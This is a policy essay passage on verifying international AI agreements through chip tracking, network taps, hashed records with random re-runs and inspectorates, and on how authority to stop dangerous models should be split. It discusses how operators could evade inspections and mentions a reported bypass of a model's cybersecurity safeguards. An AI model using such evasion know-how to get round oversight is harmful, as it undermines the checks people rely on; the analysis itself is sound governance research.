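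Each side would want proof that the other was keeping to an agreement. The simplest way to provide it would be to hand over the model, its training data and its code, but those are what a rival would most like to steal. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, because without verification, meaning evidence that does not rest on the other side's word, two states can miss an agreement that both would prefer.

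### Following the chips

Most proposals start with chips because they are the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Electricity has too many other uses, and a whole model can fit on a few hard drives. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, roughly what frontier training takes. That many chips need at least one large building and a lot of power. The supply chain is also narrow, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

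Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking chips from the factory onward rather than searching for secret data centres. They expect developers to get better at training one model across many small sites, which are hard to spot from a satellite.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare the computing time available with the time the operator can account for. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips and runs for 90 days, which makes 43.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can show how it used 42 million of them, at most 1.2 million remain for a secret project. Meta needed almost 31 million to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, so the unexplained hours could not have produced a model like that on similar chips.

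Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it complied with the rule, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether anyone has undeclared data centres. A cheater will exploit whichever of these the inspectors check least well, so checking the other three well gives little protection.

### Six layers of checking

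Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself.

The most direct layer uses security features inside the AI chips. With "secure boot", a chip runs only approved basic software, which could log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key. Some chips already offer such features, and the UK AI Security Institute used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. An agreement between rivals would be a much harder test than this friendly pilot, because inspectors would have to trust chips that the other side owns and someone else designed. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost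 $120 billion.

Network taps avoid that problem because they are separate devices, which record samples of the data passing between chips or servers. Both sides would have to trust the taps, but they could agree on one simple design, publish it and take apart randomly chosen taps to check them. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, but placing them between individual chips, where they would reveal the most, would require redesigning the surrounding hardware. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Nobody yet knows how to prove from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

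A third layer relies on sensors that measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors compare the readings with what the declared work should have needed, and re-run parts of that work to check the declaration. They have to trust the sensors and the computers that analyse the readings. A power meter is simple, but its readings are hard to interpret because a chip may use less than 1% of its capacity or around 90%, depending on the task. Inspectors could miss a small secret project if its effect on the readings was within the margin of error.

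The other three layers depend on people and could start much sooner. Whistleblower programmes would give employees regular meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report and perhaps rewards. They need employees who are willing to talk, but no special equipment. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a large violation would involve many potential witnesses. But an engineer who informs on a government may risk prison, while OpenAI's researchers risked their jobs. There will also be fewer witnesses as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

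Inspectors could also interview staff, even those unwilling to reveal anything, because many people would have to repeat the same false story without contradicting one another. Interviews have long been used in arms control and could begin almost immediately, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, carefully chosen team. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

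The last layer is national intelligence agencies, which already watch foreign data centres through satellites, intercepted messages and human sources. They need no permission to do this, and each government trusts its own agency's equipment. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a secret Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Their agencies had watched the plant for years without international inspectors knowing about it. A country without such agencies would have to take a great power's word, though it could reasonably expect the United States and China to look hard for each other's violations.

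The six layers are not fully independent. A government could weaken all three human layers at once by confining a secret project to a few vetted and closely watched people. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so one flaw in those computers could disable both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event defeats several checks that were meant to back each other up.

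### How soon could it work?

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train models efficiently across many sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. They still conclude that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though not today. New security features inside chips would take several years to reach enough data centres, while separate devices might take only several months of focused work. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

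Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research, but that states could often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

The reports differ most on verification methods that rely on people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, whereas Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone. The second view seems safer for a treaty with China, where the state can put pressure on an informant's whole family. The three reports' broad consensus is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each helped write two of them. All three also assume that governments badly want an agreement.

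Work in 2026 has advanced designs more than working equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising verification on exported American chips, whose buyers already have to accept conditions. It considers remote video inspection of data centres relatively established, but audits of how much computing cloud companies supply to customers still novel. This would be useful practice, but a Chinese military laboratory lacks the strong reason to cooperate that a Malaysian data centre has when it wants more American chips.

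### Sealed records and random re-runs

In one of the most promising methods, an operator commits to a record of its work and inspectors later re-run random parts of it. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for this method but have not built it. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

The method depends on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a larger piece of data. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can work out the data from the hash.

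The device sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It calculates a hash of every piece of data that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any computer chip, lets the operator see everything the inspectors receive and confirm that it contains no secrets.

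Weeks or months later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator must deliver the data behind those hashes to a separate group of computers that both sides have examined and guard together. Those computers recalculate the hashes. If a hash differs from the one the inspectors hold, the operator has changed or replaced the data. If the hashes match, the computers repeat the declared work, for example by giving the same question to the declared model and comparing the answers. To check training, inspectors could re-run a short stretch of it between two saved versions of the model. The inspectors learn whether the results matched, and the model never leaves the guarded room.

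They do not have to repeat everything. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, one random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *f*. All of *n* checks miss it with probability (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. This holds whether the data centre produced a million records or a billion, so the method is practical for very large sites. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that inspectors need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand.

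The formula is simple because it relies on several assumptions. Inspectors must choose records at random after the operator has sealed them, so that the operator can't prepare only the ones they will check. Each record should cover a similar amount of computing, or one false record could hide a whole training run. The re-run must also expose every false record that inspectors check. If it exposes only half of them, 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. Somebody also has to guard the building to make sure that all traffic passes through the device.

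Honest operators can also fail a check, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes similar re-runs for customers checking an AI company's work, therefore accepts results within a numerical tolerance. A tighter tolerance catches more false records but also rejects more honest ones. If an honest re-run fails one time in a thousand, a set of 300 checks has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, so a single mismatch can't justify one nuclear power accusing another. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and demand a pause or a penalty only if doubts remain.

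Several weaknesses remain even if the device works perfectly. Sampling is good at finding large-scale cheating but rarely catches a tiny violation. If one record in a million is false, 300 checks will find it about once in 3,300 inspections. Small violations will also matter more as training becomes more efficient. The operator has to store its data, including customers' conversations, for as long as inspectors may ask for it, which creates a target for thieves. Finally, the method shows only that the operator ran the model it declared. Both sides would still have to agree on a test for whether that model is dangerous.

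A data centre that nobody has declared produces no records at all, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others.

### Three existing inspectorates

Somebody has to employ the inspectors, get them access to sites and decide what their findings mean. Three organisations that check compliance with weapons treaties divide these jobs in different ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the 1993 ban on chemical weapons. Brazil and Argentina, which once had rival nuclear programmes, created a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991.

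| | Staff | Access | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | International civil servants; a country may refuse particular inspectors | Declared nuclear material, and more where a country has accepted an additional protocol | Staff report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council |
| OPCW | International civil servants; a country may refuse particular inspectors | Declared sites, and in principle any site if another member demands a "challenge inspection" | Staff report to a council of 41 countries; since 2018 they may also say who carried out attacks in Syria |
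| ABACC | Brazilians inspect Argentine sites, and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones | Nuclear material in both countries, which the IAEA also inspects | A commission of two Brazilians and two Argentines; the IAEA draws its own conclusions |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the clearest success. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States and Russia had owned most of it, so great powers sometimes let foreign inspectors watch them destroy weapons.

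The IAEA's worst failure was missing Iraq's secret bomb programme. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered the programme, part of it in other buildings at a site the agency had been visiting for years. The agency responded with the additional protocol, which gives inspectors access beyond declared material, but each country decides whether to accept it.

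Both cases suggest that inspectors are much better at checking what a government has declared than at finding what it has left out. The OPCW had the same trouble in Syria, which gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining the treaty in 2013. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. A member could have demanded a challenge inspection, but no government is known to have used that right since the treaty took effect in 1997. Demanding one would mean publicly accusing another country on evidence that might be wrong, and inviting the same treatment in return.

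ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run jointly by Brazil and Argentina, offers the most useful model for Washington and Beijing, because each country's inspectors have their own reasons to examine the other's sites carefully. However, the two countries had already begun to reconcile when they founded it, so the agency was not the only cause of the peace. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its enrichment plant behind panels to protect commercial secrets, and the IAEA eventually accepted an arrangement that let inspectors track the uranium going in and out without seeing the machines. Inspectors at an AI data centre would face a similar problem, and a device on the outside cables would apply much the same idea to the data going in and out.

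### Would a world inspectorate need watching too?

An international agency that could examine every leading model would know more about frontier AI than any government or company. It would also face the same political pressures as a national oversight body, and its staff could leak secrets.

In April 2002 the United States campaigned to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, whom it accused of bad management. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have led to inspections there and complicated the case for war. The next year an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back. An international agency can evidently be as exposed as CAISSI. Inspections can also be used for spying. In 1999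 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

Baker and colleagues see a trade-off between using a neutral inspection agency and having rivals inspect each other. A neutral agency has less motive to steal secrets, but takes longer to set up and lacks a great power's intelligence services. Rivals who inspect each other directly, as the Americans and Soviets did under their missile treaties, have a strong motive to find violations but may also try to steal secrets. A government could compromise by running its own inspection office and hiring citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

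The arrangement in Brazil and Argentina suggests a better compromise, in which rivals inspect each other and an international agency inspects them both. Like Hurwicz's guards, two rivals who inspect only each other might collude at everyone else's expense. A second inspectorate that reaches its own conclusions makes collusion harder. For AI, American, Chinese and international inspectors could all hold copies of the same hashes, and each could choose its own random sample. An agency director who wanted to protect one country would then have to persuade the other inspectors not to look. The agency would never need to possess a model, so a thief who broke into its offices would find only hashes.

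All three would still share the computers that perform the re-runs, and a hidden flaw in them could give everyone false results. Harack and colleagues hope that competent rivals can largely solve this by examining every part of the system together. Some of the proposed devices could also shut chips down if an operator broke the rules, which would give the checking agency power over a country's economy. It would be wiser not to give inspectors that power.

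### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and China have so far agreed to talks about AI but not to inspections. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

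Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up the channel and hold a regular dialogue on AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical and only a few sentences long. They do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

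A hotline verifies nothing by itself. If a laboratory in either country lost control of a model, the other government would hear about it only if officials chose to call, and it would have no way of knowing how many incidents went unreported. A hotline also helps only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Still, a working hotline would be valuable alongside inspections, because officials could ask about a suspicious result before anyone treated it as cheating.

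In November, Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could be a modest first step towards a shared test, though each side might prefer to keep its best methods to itself. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

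Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position as long as nobody asks to visit a Chinese data centre. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

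Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is the most specific promise the two countries have made about AI in 2026, and it falls in the area that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. An outsider can't tell from a missile's flight whether an officer carefully considered the launch or just followed a machine's recommendation. Bessent didn't mention any way to check that the promise is being kept. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

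The chip dispute also affects how easy verification would be. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments must cooperate. But Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. Foreign sales records will not show the chips that China makes at home. Export controls may therefore make verification easier for a few years and harder after that, unless China lets inspectors into its chip factories.

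### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can argue that since Iraq hid a bomb programme from inspectors, a government could hide a data centre, perhaps underground or inside an ordinary factory. A nuclear programme leaves physical traces, such as uranium particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth years later, whereas a model leaves none once somebody has copied it and wiped the chips. Chips already in use are a particular problem, because there are millions of them and nobody has a complete list of their owners.

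Hiding a very large project would be difficult. A government would need chips that don't appear in the factory's records, a power supply, and builders and engineers who all kept quiet for years. It might manage this once, but it would run a real risk of discovery. Secrecy is a much bigger problem for rules that a few thousand chips could break. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, because several such sites could train a large model together.

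Enforcement is a harder problem, as North Korea showed. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found from samples that the country had not told the truth about its plutonium. The agency's board referred the case to the Security Council the following year, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. China and the United States are much more powerful than North Korea, and each can veto any Security Council resolution against it.

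A treaty between rival states would have to rely on the threat that if one side cheats, the other will stop complying too. Baker and colleagues list other penalties, from sanctions to cyberattacks and even military strikes, but the worst of these could be more dangerous than the violation. The threat to stop complying works only if inspectors discover a violation before the cheating side has gained a decisive lead. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a state might gain that lead in a few months, and yearly inspection reports would come too late.

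Time is also short. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, and it took another four years to come into force, but a frontier model can be out of date in six months. Some of the devices rivals would need to check each other do not exist, and after building them, engineers would have to spend months or years attacking them to find flaws.

Many Americans conclude that winning the race is safer than negotiating. AsiaOne reports that Bessent considers US laboratories' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and Thiergart concede that international agreements may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security keep the United States ahead, since Washington could then control frontier AI through domestic law. But this strategy would require everyone else to trust one government and the handful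 of companies it supervises. It would also fail if China caught up or somebody stole the leading model.

The history of nuclear testing suggests a more modest course. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union, and within ten months they agreed on a partial test ban. They had wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. They therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect with its own instruments, and left underground tests for later. Washington and Beijing could similarly start by monitoring the largest training runs, which are the hardest to hide, and counting the chips in declared data centres while engineers build the first verification devices and test them against attack. This would leave smaller projects unchecked, and both governments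 should say so openly, because a treaty that claims to cover more than its inspectors can see would give the public false confidence.

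## How should the power to stop a model be divided?

If inspectors find that a model is dangerous, somebody needs the authority to stop it. That can mean blocking a release, withdrawing a model already on sale, or ordering a developer to halt training or internal use. Whoever holds this power can mistakenly allow a dangerous model, which may lead to deaths, or block a safe one, which deprives people of a useful tool and can badly damage the company that built it. An authority that becomes stricter without getting better evidence will allow fewer dangerous models but block more safe ones.

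### Three authorities and a vote

Suppose three authorities each test every new model. Each one misses a real danger 20% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe model 5% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so an error by one does not make an error by another more likely.

If any one of them can block a model, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss the danger, which has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, chance of happening. However, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks a safe model is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Other voting rules give very different results.

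| Rule | Dangerous models let through | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One authority decides alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three may block | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree to block | 48.8% | About 0.01% |

The majority rule beats a single authority on both counts. Requiring unanimity to stop a model lets through almost half of the dangerous models.

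The choice between the other two rules depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous. Under the majority rule, the authorities let about one of the ten through and block seven safe models. If any one authority may block a model, they will probably catch all ten, but they also block about 141 safe models. The stricter rule is worth it only if one dangerous release does more harm than about 140 wrong blocks. That is plausible for a model that helps people make pathogens, but much less so for one that writes slightly insecure software. The length of a block also matters, because a mistaken two-week delay does far less harm than a permanent ban.

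### When all three fail together

The figure of 0.8% depends heavily on the authorities being independent. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that one event silences all three. They might all use the same faulty test, for example, or one minister might tell them all to keep quiet. If any one may block, the chance of missing a danger becomes:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.107, or 10.7%

This common-cause failure makes misses about 13 times as frequent. Adding a fourth authority exposed to the same event lowers the miss rate only to 10.1%, and no number of authorities can bring it below 10%. Keeping three authorities but halving the chance of the shared failure lowers the miss rate to 5.8%. Two authorities with a 5% chance of failing together would miss less often, at 8.8%, than a hundred with a 10% chance.

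Legislators who want safer oversight should therefore find out who funds the existing authorities, who wrote their tests and who can dismiss their heads before creating another. The number of authorities involved can be misleading. Eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the suits share the same counsel and large identical passages. Sharing lawyers saves money, and different courts will hear the cases, but a mistake in the common argument probably appears in all eight. When the American and British institutes assess a model jointly, as they did with Kimi K3, they pool their skills but give up an independent second assessment.

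### Can an extra safeguard do harm?

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan, responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan argued that adding guards can make a facility less secure. One of the new guards might be a thief, and a guard can get past defences that would stop an outsider. Guards may also become less alert if they expect their colleagues to notice whatever they miss, which Sagan called social shirking. Finally, managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

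AI oversight could go wrong in the same ways. Giving a third testing body a copy of a model's weights gives thieves a third place to steal them. A developer with three safety certificates may release a model that it would have held back with one. Shirking could cancel the benefit of the extra bodies. If each of three authorities relies on the others so much that it misses 60% of dangers instead of 20%, together they miss 21.6%, slightly more than one diligent authority would.

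The evidence for Sagan's argument is limited. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Matthew Bunn, an expert on nuclear security, added that a larger force can make guards feel less like valued members of a team, and cited some interview evidence that this had happened at US plants. But in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn also pointed out that Sagan's reasoning shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

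Shirking is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce. If each authority has to record its findings before it sees the others', everyone will later know which of them missed a danger. Airport security services test their screeners by sending fake weapons through the machines, and a government could likewise send each authority a model with a known flaw.

### A liar among the authorities

The voting example assumed that the authorities were honest. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied how a group can agree when some of its members lie. They imagined generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. They proved that, with only oral messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Withstanding one traitor therefore takes at least four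 generals, and withstanding two takes at least seven.

Suppose a developer sends its test results to regulators in Sacramento and Brussels, who compare notes by telephone. Sacramento receives a "fail", but Brussels reports receiving a "pass". Sacramento cannot tell whether the developer sent two different results or Brussels is lying. If London also receives the results, each regulator can compare all three versions and accept the majority result. The honest regulators will then reach the same answer, as long as only one of the four parties lies.

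The theorem is about whether regulators agree, not whether they are right. If every honest regulator uses the same faulty test, they will all agree on a wrong answer. The theorem also takes the number of traitors as given, but nobody knows how many agencies a determined government could bring under its control.

Another difficulty is that the proof that enough loyal generals can agree assumes reliable communication. According to lecture notes from Imperial College London, every message must arrive correctly, the receiver must know who sent it, and people must be able to detect a missing message. Government agencies often fail to meet the last condition. In June 2026, CAISI had no fixed publication dates, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had withheld a report or the centre had never written one.

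Requiring signatures would be cheaper than recruiting more regulators. Lamport and colleagues also showed that if nobody can forge a signed message, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. A law could therefore require developers to sign one set of test results and send it to every authority. If a developer sent Brussels a different version, the two signed versions would prove the deception.

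### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, many national authorities can stop the same product. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of an aircraft's certification to the manufacturer's own employees. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The new plane's MCAS software could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not know how much it had changed.

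European and Canadian regulators relied heavily on the FAA's work when they accepted the plane in 2017. The plane therefore had several approvals, but they all depended on much the same evidence, most of which Boeing had produced.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

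China's regulator grounded the plane the next day, and Indonesia's soon followed. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March. The FAA said that evening that its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the plane on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights. The United States did so that afternoon, the last of the major regulators to act.

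Overlapping authority helped here because the FAA could not keep the plane flying in other countries' airspace, and each grounding made the FAA's position harder to defend. The other regulators also had weaker ties to Boeing. China was in a trade dispute with Washington, so its motives may have been mixed, but as Madison argued, a rival's ambition can still be a useful check.

Two similar crashes of a new model within five months were strong grounds for suspicion, although the FAA had a reasonable argument for waiting. The first regulators to act knew little more than it did about the cause, and routinely grounding aircraft on suspicion would keep many safe ones out of service. Independent power to stop the plane became useful only after 346 people had died, because the other regulators had not measured the danger independently beforehand. European officials afterwards reviewed the plane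 themselves and let it fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

### Who could ground a model today?

The EU has the clearest power to stop a model. The AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

The US government has no law designed for stopping a model, so it has improvised. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Two weeks later officials simply asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

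The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on reports and fines, and none lets an official order a model off the market. A state judge might still do so. On 12 November four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of breaking a California law on unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. A court is an awkward authority for this job because the judge has no laboratory to test models, and the requested order would cover all five companies regardless of what each new model could do. Its advantage is that no president can dismiss a California judge.

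Having several authorities protects people less in AI than in aviation. When Europe grounds a plane, people there are safe from it crashing on them. When Europe bans a model, its hospitals lose access, but their patients can still be infected by a pathogen that somebody makes with the model in another country. The most useful authority is one that has jurisdiction over the developer's offices, computers and staff. For most leading American developers, that means California and the federal government. The EU's influence is indirect, although a developer that risks losing European customers may delay a model everywhere.

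### One national rule or fifty?

The Trump administration wants to reduce the states' role through preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has not passed such a law for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The administration then tried other methods. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order signed on 11 December, created a task force in the Justice Department whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify states with "onerous" AI laws and make them ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also told other agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.

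Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission cannot override state law either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

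Even if EPIC is right, the threat of a lawsuit can change a law before any judge has ruled. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a version that, EPIC says, lacks many of the original's safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a Republican legislator's frontier AI bill died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). States elect their own governments, but all of them take federal money and can face federal lawsuits, so the same pressure can weaken many of them at once.

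There is a good case for a single national standard. The executive order argues that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, and that some states are regulating business beyond their borders. Arguing for their draft bill in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so protection should not depend on a person's zip code (quoted by DLA Piper). The voting example also supports a national standard. If each of 50 states could block a model alone and wrongly blocked 5% of safe models, 92% of safe models would be blocked by at least one state.

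That calculation does not describe the three present state frontier laws, which give no official a veto. They impose similar duties, and the heaviest fall on a few rich companies. The industry's best-known estimate of the benefits of preemption is also weak evidence. CCIA, a technology trade group, calculated in 2025 that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

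The division of power depends heavily on how a federal law is written. The June draft would have suspended state laws on developing AI models for three years. State attorneys general could still have sued companies for breaking the federal rules, but the federal government could have frozen those lawsuits by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). An administration could therefore have taken over a strong case against a friendly company and pursued it feebly. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, complained that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

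Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the ban in July. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. The narrower ban won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws remain in force.

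A federal floor that lets states pass stricter laws would keep a second authority in place, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose the federal rule requires incident reports within 72 hours, and a state requires them within 24 but exempts models that a company uses only internally. The state law has a stricter deadline but covers fewer models, and a court might need years to decide whether the state can enforce it.

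Congress could avoid much of this argument by setting the duties in one national law and letting state attorneys general enforce it without federal permission. Companies would have one set of rules, and no single official could protect a favoured developer. US competition law already works roughly like this. In 2019 a group of states sued to stop the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint, which federal officials later approved. The states lost, but only after a judge had heard the evidence in open court. Attorneys general might still interpret an AI law in different ways, so Congress could send appeals to one court.

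### Limits on the power to stop

Officials can also misuse a stop power to punish a critic or help a competitor. The June directive against Anthropic shows how little protection a developer has now. Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government may have been right, but it had given a judge or a rival tester almost nothing to examine.

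A written finding would correct this. It should describe what the model can do, the evidence, the expected harm, and any milder measures the authority considered. Officials who have put their reason in writing cannot easily replace it later with a better one. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Judge Lin could test the official explanation because the government had to produce its records.

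Every stop should also have an expiry date, as temporary restraining orders do in American federal courts. A judge may issue one without hearing the other side, but must record why, and the order normally expires within 14 days, with one extension of the same length. An expiry date means little if renewal is automatic. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

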